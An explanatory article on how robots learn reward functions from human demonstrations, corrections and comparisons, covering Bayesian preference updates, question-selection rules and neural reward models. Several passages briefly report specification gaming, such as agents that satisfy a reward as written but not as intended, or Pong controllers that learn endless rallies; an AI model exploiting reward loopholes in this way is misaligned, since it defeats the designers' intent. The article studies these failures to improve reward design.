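# Human feedback, reward models and preference elicitation as sources of robot rewards: a comparison

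## What does a robot learn a reward from, and how does it read a person's answer?

A robot that acts for people needs some way to tell better behaviour from worse. In much of robotics this is a reward function, a rule that gives each trajectory a number, higher for behaviour the person wants more. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states (where the arm and the objects are) and actions (what the motors do). A planner can search for the trajectory with the highest reward, and reinforcement learning can train a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Both methods maximise the reward function they are given, even if it is wrong. Reward learning is the attempt to get this function from what people show, change, choose or stop, instead of from a programmer's formula.

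### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

Researchers repeatedly use versions of a scene in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee down to a table, past a seated person and an open laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a mug and a nearby person to explain what a push on the arm might mean. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds the laptop and gives participants four objectives: keep the mug level, keep it low over the table, keep the arm away from the laptop, and keep the arm away from the person.

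To write a reward by hand, a programmer must first choose features, the measurable aspects of a trajectory on which the reward may depend. Defining each feature requires further decisions. In the mug task of *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the laptop feature covers a horizontal radius of 0.3 metres at any height, because the arm should not pass over the laptop at all. The feature for the seated person counts closeness more heavily in front of them than at their side. The programmer must then weight the features, deciding, for example, how many centimetres of clearance from the laptop five degrees of tilt is worth. Hardly anyone could say, and the answer differs between households. Losey and colleagues point out that it can also change from one day to the next.

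Experts get this wrong too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They could calculate how nine of the reward functions would score two drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a driver would be acceptable who crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. A car that is penalized heavily for every collision may learn early in training to stay put, which is a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small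 penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Five years later Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe trial and error as common among expert practitioners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of agents that satisfied an objective as written but not as intended, reports that experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes. A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. If it has no term for a laptop, for example, it gives a path over the keyboard the same score as a path around it.

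Driving has far more relevant attributes than the mug task, so these failure rates don't carry over directly. A careful engineer could probably write a tolerable mug reward, but can't know how this particular person trades tilt against clearance, so people have to supply that information.

### Feedback, reward models and elicitation

The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" tends to obscure the differences between three things. Feedback is the evidence, meaning what the person did or said. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, fitted to that evidence to predict the reward of trajectories the person never saw. Preference elicitation is choosing what to ask so that the answers determine the reward.

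The kind of feedback, the form of the reward model and the method of choosing questions can vary independently. A hundred answers about pairs of mug trajectories could train a neural network or narrow down four weights in a formula. The robot could have drawn the pairs at random or chosen each one based on earlier answers. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of network to six kinds of feedback and changed only the training target. For scores from 1 to 10, the network learns to predict the score. For a corrected trajectory, it learns to rank the corrected version above the original, and for a demonstration, it learns to rank the demonstration above random behaviour.

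Choosing which questions to ask matters because some answers reveal very little. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration reveals what the person would do at every time step, whereas a choice between two trajectories reveals only the choice. How much human effort it takes to learn from comparisons therefore depends on which model they are used to train and how the pairs were chosen.

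The main kinds of feedback are demonstrations, corrections, ratings, comparisons, rankings and emergency stops. A demonstration is a trajectory the person produces to show the robot what to do, by guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching), using a joystick, or doing the task in front of a camera. A correction is a change the person makes to a trajectory the robot is carrying out or has proposed, such as a push that lowers the mug. A rating is a score for a single trajectory, such as a thumbs-up or a seven out of ten. In a comparison, or preference query, the person sees two trajectories and chooses the one they prefer. In a ranking, they put more than two in order of preference. In an emergency stop, the person halts the robot.

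Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, identify a weakness in each of the main types of feedback. Demonstrations require a person who can do the task, and corrections require one who can locate the error. Ratings drift with the rater's attention. Rankings don't show how good each option is in absolute terms. For example, someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton who tries two bad gaits may have no idea which to prefer, and the answer would not reveal that both were bad.

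Usage of these terms varies. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count a bare "that was wrong" signal as a correction, though it is a rating under the definitions above.

### The reward as a weighted sum

Much of the work on robots that learn from few answers assumes a linear reward:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

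Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its k features, each summed along the trajectory, and w is the list of weights. For the mug, k is four. The robot can compute φ for any trajectory but does not know w, so learning the reward means learning w.

A weighted sum can capture a good deal of complexity because its features can be complex. The laptop feature, for example, includes a sharp threshold at a radius of 0.3 metres, but the reward is still a plain sum. Shi and Knox defend the linear form on these grounds, following an argument Ng and Russell made in 2000, and add that people can read the resulting reward. However, a robot with this kind of reward can learn only trade-offs among features it already has.

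Doubling every weight in w doesn't change the order in which trajectories rank, so only the direction of w matters for deciding which is best. With four features, there are therefore three numbers to learn.

### From an answer to a belief

If people always picked the trajectory with the higher reward, each comparison would cut the space of possible weights in two, and the robot could throw away the half that contradicts the answer. Shi and Knox build their method on exactly this picture. People slip, though, and one slip would then discard the true weights for good. The usual remedy is noisy-rational choice (also called Boltzmann-rational), the assumption that people pick better options more often, with probability growing exponentially in reward. For a comparison between trajectories A and B it gives the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

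P(person picks A | w) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. For a given β, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. At β = 1, a difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95, so mistakes are most likely when the rewards are close. Since β multiplies the reward, doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. Merker and colleagues therefore cap the length of the weight vector w at 1 and use β to represent reliability.

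The formula runs from weights to answers. The robot needs the reverse, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / Z

P(w) is the robot's belief before the answer, a probability for each candidate w, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

As an example of one update, suppose the robot keeps only two features of the mug task, clearance from the laptop and uprightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Trajectory A swings wide of the laptop but tips the mug, so its features are (1, 0). Trajectory B keeps the mug level but crosses the keyboard, so its features are (0, 1). The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person cares only about the laptop, with w = (1, 0), or only about spills, with w = (0, 1). The person picks A.

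If the first hypothesis is true, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, so at β = 1 the chance of this answer is e / (e + 1) = 0.73. If the second is true, the rewards swap and the chance is 0.27. Multiplying each chance by the prior of 0.50 gives about 0.37 and 0.13. Dividing each by their sum raises belief in the laptop hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.73 and lowers belief in the other to 0.27.

The answer reduced the robot's uncertainty only slightly, from 1 bit to 0.84. The answer B would have reduced it by the same amount, so the question's information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty, is 0.16 bits. If the person picks A again, the robot's belief rises to 0.88; if they pick B, it returns to 0.50. Even with only two hypotheses and a person who answers exactly as the formula assumes, the robot needs about six of these questions on average before either hypothesis reaches 0.95, and it settles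 on the wrong one about one time in twenty.

In practice the weights vary continuously, so the robot can't list every candidate. Merker and colleagues represent the belief by a large sample of weight vectors, drawn in proportion to their probability. Researchers who fit neural networks usually look for the single setting of the network that makes the observed answers most likely, instead of representing a belief. Both methods use the same likelihood formula, but the single best fit doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty.

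### All feedback as choice

The Bradley–Terry model handles comparisons, but inferring a reward from a push on the robot's arm or a press of the stop button requires a different model. For years researchers built a separate one for each kind of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model that treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, many of them unstated, and assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose options with higher reward.

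The account has three parts. The choice set C holds the options the robot believes the person was choosing among. The grounding function ψ turns each option into a trajectory, because the reward is defined only for trajectories and a button press is not one. (An option may also map to a spread of trajectories, in which case the expected reward counts.) The likelihood then has the same shape as before:

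P(person chooses c | w) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every c′ in C

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | None needed: each option is a trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | None needed |
| Correction | Every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the displaced point |
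| Emergency stop | Press the button, or do nothing | The path so far, then standing still; or the whole planned path |

For a comparison the sum has two terms and the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

A demonstration has the same form, but the denominator sums over every path the arm could take. Someone who guides the mug along one path has passed over all the others, so a single demonstration can rule out many weightings. Nobody can compute a sum over so many paths exactly for a real arm, so practical methods approximate it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) breaks the demonstration into a sequence of choices, one per action, each judged by the reward it leads to.

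With a correction most of the work lies in the grounding. A push is a force at one instant, and the robot has to guess which whole trajectory the person had in mind. Losey and colleagues keep the two ends of the planned path fixed, move the touched point and let its neighbours follow, as if the path were elastic. They also assume that people avoid effort, so the intended path should lie near the planned one. After some approximation the update becomes very simple:

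new w = old w + α [φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)]

where α sets the size of the step. If a push brings the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up, and the arm stays lower for the rest of the task, including over a second table nobody has pushed it towards. A push is a blunt instrument, however. The hand that lowers the mug may also tip it, and this rule would then record the tilt as something the person wanted. Losey and colleagues therefore offer a second version that assumes each push is about one feature, works out which is the most likely, and updates only that weight.

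A robot can read an emergency stop as a preference for halting here over continuing the planned path, but the stop doesn't show why the person prefers it. If the arm was about to carry a tilted mug across the laptop, someone who cares only about the laptop would stop it, and so would someone who cares only about spills. The stop therefore barely changes the probabilities of the two hypotheses from the worked example. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* extracts more information from the same event by modelling the person as choosing when to stop along a path they can foresee. The choice set then has one option for each time step, so a halt just short of the laptop is different evidence from a halt at the start. If doing nothing is also an option, it counts as evidence in favour of the path, even when the person was simply looking at the laptop screen.

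Ratings are harder to interpret as choices. Metz and colleagues treat a score as a direct measurement of reward, with no choice set. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Their paper interprets a reward as a choice of the robot's trajectory over the expected one, and a punishment as the reverse. This lets the robot treat a rating as a choice, but it has to guess the expected trajectory, which it may never have observed.

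The common form lets the robot combine different kinds of evidence. If the person's actions are independent given the true reward, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, so a demonstration, a push and an emergency stop on different days all update the same belief about w. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops this way.

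The weak point is the choice set, which both sides can see in a comparison but the robot's designer has to assume in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. In the worked example, suppose the person demonstrated trajectory A, and the designer's choice set contained B plus a second level route over the keyboard, also with features (0, 1). The person now appears to have turned down two level routes instead of one, and belief in the laptop hypothesis goes to 0.79 rather than 0.73. The extra confidence is sound if the second route really was open to them. But if their elbow would have hit the cabinet, or they never thought of that route, the robot has become more confident because of an option they never rejected. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a bad enough model of the person, the learned reward could end up worse than one a designer writes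 by hand.

### What makes one method better than another

Query cost is the time one answer takes, including the person's waiting, viewing and deciding time and the robot's time, multiplied by the number of answers needed. If a mug trajectory lasts 15 seconds, one comparison takes 30 seconds of viewing, and the six answers from the worked example take three minutes, before counting any time to decide. A demonstration might take longer than one comparison but less time overall if it replaces several comparisons.

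User burden is the mental effort, physical effort and frustration that teaching a robot causes the person. It depends on more than time, so two minutes of forcing a stiff arm into position can be worse than five minutes of sitting and choosing between videos. The standard measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done, with separate ratings for several factors, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration.

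Robustness is how well the learned reward holds up under two kinds of error. The person may slip and choose the option they like less, or the robot may assume something false about the person or the task, which is called misspecification. The coefficient β allows for slips, and further answers tend to outweigh them. A method that copes with slips can still fail under misspecification. Suppose the person keeps picking trajectory A because it is slower, but speed is not among the robot's features. Each answer then raises the robot's confidence that the person cares about the laptop.

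Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records and kept 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot and researchers examined how the person and the robot affected each other. Eight of the 20 studies report how many pieces of feedback were collected. Five measure cognitive load, typically with NASA-TLX, and only two check whether the feedback was correct.

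## How does a robot decide which comparison to ask for?

The mug comparison in the worked example yielded 0.16 bits, so the robot needed about six answers to decide between two hypotheses. A better pair of trajectories could have settled it in one. In active preference learning, the robot estimates before each question how much it would learn from each candidate pair, then shows the person the pair with the highest estimate.

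A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, however well the robot chooses the question. The four weights in the mug task amount to three unknown numbers, and estimating each to within a tenth of its range takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). The robot therefore needs about ten comparisons, even if each one yields a full bit.

### The elicitation loop

The robot repeats four steps:

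1. It draws a large sample of weight vectors from its current belief. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, draw 1,000.
2. For each candidate pair of trajectories, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compute how likely each answer is under every sampled weight vector. A scoring rule, or acquisition function, turns these probabilities into one number per pair.
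3. It shows the person the pair with the highest score.
4. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule and starts again.

The robot can build each pair of trajectories from scratch by searching over all possible motor commands, which is slow, or it can choose from a set of ready-made pairs. For *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 pairs from random commands and computed their features in advance. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out that a robot can learn the true reward even from comparisons between poor trajectories, as long as the pairs cover the features well.

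This loop is greedy, meaning it chooses each question without planning later ones. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for problems of realistic size.

### Volume removal and its flaw

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) scored pairs by volume removal. When the robot does a Bayesian update on an answer, its probabilities of the possible reward functions add up to less than 1 until it rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. In a simulated driving task, this method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

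Let p̄ be the average probability, across the sampled weights, that the person picks trajectory A. If they pick A, a share p̄ of the belief survives and 1 − p̄ disappears. If they pick B, p̄ disappears. The expected volume removed is therefore

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This peaks at ½ when p̄ = ½, so the rule favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict. (Sadigh and colleagues maximise the smaller of the two possible removals instead of the average, which has the same optimum.)

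*Asking Easy Questions* contains a short proof that maximizing volume removal can favor a useless question. Suppose A and B are the same trajectory. The person then picks A with probability ½ whatever their weights are, so p̄ = ½ and the pair gets the highest possible score. But the answer is random, so it halves the robot's belief in every weight vector, and rescaling restores the original belief. Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the imperfect search, since it tends to get stuck on a lower-scoring pair that happens to be more informative.

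Pairs that are similar but not identical cause the same problem. In the paper's example, a household robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be what the person wants. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds.

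### Information gain

The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is to score each pair by its information gain, which the paper writes as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's own indecision between the two trajectories. Volume removal accounts for only the robot's uncertainty.

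The table works this out for two equally likely hypotheses about the weights, with β = 1.

| Pair of trajectories | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person can't tell them apart | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Each hypothesis favours a different one, by a reward gap of 1 (73% correct answers) | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.50 |
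| Each hypothesis favours a different one, by a gap of 3 (95.3% correct) | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.50 |
| Both hypotheses favour the same one, by a gap of 3 (95.3% correct) | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 bits | 0.09 |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score. Information gain scores them differently, and a single answer to the third moves the robot's belief from 0.50 to 0.95. The fourth pair is just as easy for the person to answer, but the robot learns nothing from it because it could already predict the answer. Information gain therefore favours easy questions without a separate term for ease, but only where the hypotheses predict different answers.

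The same is true of the plate example. Suppose the person's reward drops by 1 for every metre per second away from their preferred speed. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second then yields about 0.76 bits of information, while a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 yields about 0.007, even though both split the range at the same point. Scoring a pair by the information it yields takes about as much computation as scoring it by volume removal.

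The robot uses the choice formula to judge how easy a question is for the person. If two trajectories differ greatly in reward but the person can't see the difference on video, the robot will still rate the question highly. Bıyık and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it relies on a model of the person.

### When to stop

Answering questions takes effort, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, expressed in bits, from each question's information gain. The robot stops when every question's penalty exceeds its information gain. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, for example, the robot would ask about the third pair in the table once and then stop, because asking again would yield only 0.16 bits.

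This rule can be proved optimal. Suppose the cost of every question now exceeds the information it is expected to add, and consider any list of further questions. The information from the whole list is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it. Because the answers overlap, each adds on average no more than it would if the robot asked that question now. The total cost of the list therefore exceeds the information it is expected to add, so the robot should stop. Conversely, if some question is expected to add at least as much information as its cost, the robot loses nothing on average by asking it.

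The step about overlap holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, and an answer can make a later question more informative. For example, with four equally likely hypotheses and a person who always answers correctly, asking whether the first hypothesis is true yields 0.81 bits at the start. If an earlier answer has ruled out the last two hypotheses, the same question yields 1 bit. A robot that follows the stopping rule can therefore stop too early.

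Setting the cost of a question is a bigger difficulty in practice. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated people to set it at the point where learning levelled off. When they tested it on another 100, the rule stopped close to the best point in every task. With real people, a designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

### What greedy selection guarantees

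A robot that uses volume removal and looks only one question ahead removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 95% of the best strategy's volume, it needs about three times as many. Bıyık and Sadigh note that this result assumes people answer according to the noisy-rational formula, and that the proof ignores errors from sampling the weights, from sampling the candidate trajectories and from an imperfect search for the best pair.

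Even under those conditions, a robot can satisfy the bound without learning anything about the person. For example, a robot that showed only identical pairs would learn nothing, yet it would remove half the remaining volume with every question.

*Asking Easy Questions* claimed a similar guarantee for information gain. The longer version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), drops the claim and explains that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular. This means that questions have diminishing returns when the list is fixed in advance, but not always when each question depends on earlier answers, as in the example with four hypotheses. Information gain therefore lacks the guarantee, although it is the better rule in experiments.

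### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract dynamical system, a car on a highway, a machine that tosses an object into a basket, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors and simulated people who answered by the noisy-rational formula. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights. Information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes on its questions, especially the early ones. Allowing "about equal" as an answer helped volume removal, partly because identical pairs no longer got the top score, but it still did worse than information gain. Information gain reduced mistakes only slightly compared with random questions.

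The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). These questions also included fewer pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, though this difference was significant only in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

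So people do notice the difference, and it affects the robot's behaviour. However, the conditions were favourable, because participants first ranked the features by importance to make their answers more consistent, which someone at home would not normally do. The study also had no group that answered random questions, so it shows which of the two selection rules is better, but not how much either one saves compared with asking at random.

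### Batches: less information, shorter waits

A rule that scores questions only by how many bits of information they provide leaves out the time the robot takes to find them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports an earlier experiment with the Fetch arm in which volume removal took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Over 15 questions, participants waited more than 11 minutes, and several complained. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that methods that choose questions only for the learning outcome overlook what users expect.

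A batch method chooses several questions at once, typically ten, and updates the belief only after the person has answered them all. The robot searches for questions once per batch instead of once per answer, and several people who share the same preferences can answer in parallel. However, the robot can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth question.

Asking the ten highest-scoring questions works badly because they tend to be near copies of one another. Finding the best combination is infeasible because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed several shortcuts. The most successful, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and drops the less informative one until ten remain.

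Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh later added a method based on determinantal point processes, which give each possible batch a score that rises with the information in its questions and falls with their similarity. For two questions with similarity s (from 0 to 1), the score is multiplied by 1 − s², so two near copies with s = 0.9 keep 19% of their score, while two very different questions with s = 0.1 keep 99%. The robot builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most.

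Six batch methods were tested on five simulated tasks, with 100 random rewards per task and simulated people who made no mistakes. After 60 comparisons (90 in the spacecraft-landing task), the determinantal method had learned fastest in every task except spacecraft landing, where successive elimination was fastest. Choosing the ten highest-scoring comparisons ranked last overall.

The batch methods took an average of 3 or 4 seconds to generate a question, while the one-at-a-time method took 36 to 146 seconds, depending on the task. This comparison overstates the benefit of batching, because the one-at-a-time method built its trajectories from scratch while the batch methods chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs. *Asking Easy Questions* had already used a set of that size to choose questions one at a time. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh acknowledge the bias but argue that batching would still be faster,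 because the robot scores the candidates and resamples its belief only once for every ten answers.

Whether batching questions is worthwhile depends on how long the person spends on each one. A mug comparison takes 30 seconds to watch. If choosing questions one at a time adds 36 seconds to each and batching adds 3, a question takes 66 seconds without batching and 33 with it. Batching then saves time as long as it needs fewer than twice as many questions.

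Bıyık and Sadigh also tried successive elimination, combined with volume removal, on ten people who each answered 150 questions per task. The driving became sensible after about 70 answers, and the tossing became reasonable after about 100. Both tasks have four weights, like the mug, so these figures are seven to ten times the minimum of ten comparisons. Some of the excess is probably because several people were unsure how to compare two throws when one landed between the baskets.

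### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

Information gain treats every reduction in uncertainty about the weights as equally valuable, even if it makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the laptop is at the far end of the table, where no sensible path would take the mug. The best path is the same however much the person cares about the laptop, but the robot may still ask questions to find out.

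Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by how bad a mistake would be. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For any two plausible weight vectors, the robot finds the best path under each. The regret of the first path is its cost under the second weights, divided by the lowest possible cost under those weights. A regret of 1.5 means that the first path would cost 50% more than necessary if the second weights were true. The robot adds this to the second path's regret under the first weights, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two weight vectors, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result. Either answer makes the robot less likely to make one of the worst remaining mistakes.

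Wilde and colleagues compared this rule, maximum regret, with information gain over ten questions, in 200 simulated runs per task. In the driving task with four features, information gain estimated the true weights more accurately, but both methods produced equally good driving. With more driving features, maximum regret brought the typical excess cost close to zero by the eighth question, while information gain stalled at about 5%, and at up to 20% in its worse runs. In a navigation task with 19 features, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Its questions were also at least as easy for the simulated people, who answered 94% of them correctly in the four-feature driving task, against 84% for information gain.

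One objection is that the laptop may be somewhere else tomorrow, and then the weight the robot didn't learn will matter. Wilde and colleagues tested this by moving the other car to new positions. The learned weights' performance in the original scene predicted their performance in the new scenes (a correlation of 0.92) much better than their closeness to the true weights did (0.28). In the navigation task, though, neither measure predicted performance. Each feature described one area of the map, so learning one route taught the robot little about the areas along another. The laptop is also a local feature, which suggests that learning only what today's table requires is risky for a household robot.

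Maximum regret also needs the best path for every weight vector it considers, and finding those paths takes a lot of computation for a real arm. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement. The designer supplies an alignment function that measures how similar two rewards are in the respects that matter, such as whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same order. The robot then picks the question that it expects to make two rewards drawn at random from its updated belief most alike. Once all the plausible rewards agree in those respects, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain. Information gain is the special case in which the function counts only how concentrated the belief is.

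The designer can also evaluate similarity on the trajectories the robot will face after training. This deals with the moved laptop directly if the designer can foresee where it might go. In one experiment, the robot learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed one model of robot arm, and the learned reward had to work for another. All three alignment functions that Ellis and colleagues tried beat information gain on this task, and across their experiments the improvement reached 85%. The answers came from simulated people who were right about 95% of the time. Wilde and colleagues also relied on simulation, so neither rule has the evidence from real users that information gain has.

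### When random questions are good enough

In simulations by Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, batch selection outperformed random questions, mainly because many of the random questions were redundant. The gap should widen as the robot learns. At first it can't predict the answer to most pairs, so almost any clear comparison is useful. Later it can predict most answers, so a random pair will rarely teach it anything new.

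Active selection can lose this advantage if the search for a good question fails. In the tossing and spacecraft tasks, choosing questions one at a time did poorly in both batch papers, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect the search was settling on inferior pairs. Selection can also take too long. While a robot spends a minute finding the ideal mug comparison, the person could have watched two random ones, so the ideal comparison has to be more informative than three random ones together to justify the search.

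Selecting comparisons by information gain also requires a belief over the reward weights to sample from, which is practical when there are only a handful of weights. Ellis and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to rewards with very many parameters, such as neural networks.

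## How many answers does a neural reward model need?

By the same count that gave ten comparisons for the mug task, fixing five independent weights to within a tenth of their range takes about 17 perfect yes-or-no answers, each worth a full bit (log₂ 100,000 = 16.6). A neural network has far more weights. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used a reward model with three layers of 256 units. The connections between those layers alone have 131,072 weights, which would take about 435,000 perfect answers to fix to the same precision. At four seconds per answer, that is twelve 40-hour weeks. (Methods that ask for richer answers, such as Freeform Preference Learning, try to get more than one bit from each.)

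Researchers have trained useful neural reward models with fewer than a thousand answers. So few answers can't determine the network's weights, but many different settings of the weights give nearly the same reward to everything the robot does, and there is no need to tell them apart. Networks also tend to give similar rewards to similar situations, so an answer about one path for carrying a mug affects the predicted reward of thousands of paths near it. The robot produces new trajectories as it practises, without any effort from the person, and new questions can cover its behaviour as it changes. Pretraining on other tasks can also start the network close to a sensible reward.

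Smoothness and pretraining both build in assumptions, though, that can be wrong for a particular person. For example, the reward changes sharply when the mug moves a centimetre across the edge of the laptop's 0.3-metre zone, but a network trained on few answers will probably learn a more gradual change.

### The training loop of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the loop that PEBBLE and several later methods build on. Three processes run at the same time:

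1. A controller acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts the resulting trajectories into segments of one to two seconds and shows pairs of them to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Gradient descent refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The reward model assigns a number to each time step, and a segment's reward is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two segments' sums into a probability for each answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is −ln P(answer). If segment A totals 2 and segment B totals 1, the predicted probability of A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Each update raises the predicted reward along the chosen segment and lowers it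 along the other, and the change is larger when the model gave the person's answer a low probability. A single answer doesn't show which moment made a segment better, so the model needs many answers about different segments to work that out.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer at or below 0.95, which limits how much one mistake on an easy question can distort the reward.

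Instead of computing a full probability distribution over the weights, they trained three networks, each on a different random resample of the answers, and used the average of their outputs as the reward. To choose questions, they generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. They call this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random.

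The timing of the answers also matters. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained controller, and the rest were collected during training, at a decreasing rate. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some controllers learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

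| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but never cleared the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
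| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took 35 to 58 minutes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the backflip as needing "900 bits of feedback". That figure counts every answer as a full bit, the most one answer could carry.

The robotics result is less surprising than the size of the network suggests because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the true rewards in those eight tasks were all quadratic functions of the network's inputs. A quadratic in 20 inputs, for example, has 230 coefficients that affect comparisons, and determining each of them to one part in ten would take about 760 perfect answers. The Atari rewards depended on screen images and took nearly eight times as many answers as the robotics tasks.

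### Exploration and pretraining

One way PEBBLE reduces the number of answers it needs is by having the robot explore without feedback before it asks any questions. During this phase, the robot receives a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. An untrained controller mostly moves at random, which gives a person little to judge, whereas exploration produces varied and coherent behaviour to ask about.

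The other change is to reuse experience. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that could cope with a changing reward model, so they trained their controllers with on-policy methods, which learn only from what the current controller has just done. Lee and colleagues instead store all past experience and recompute its rewards whenever the reward model changes.

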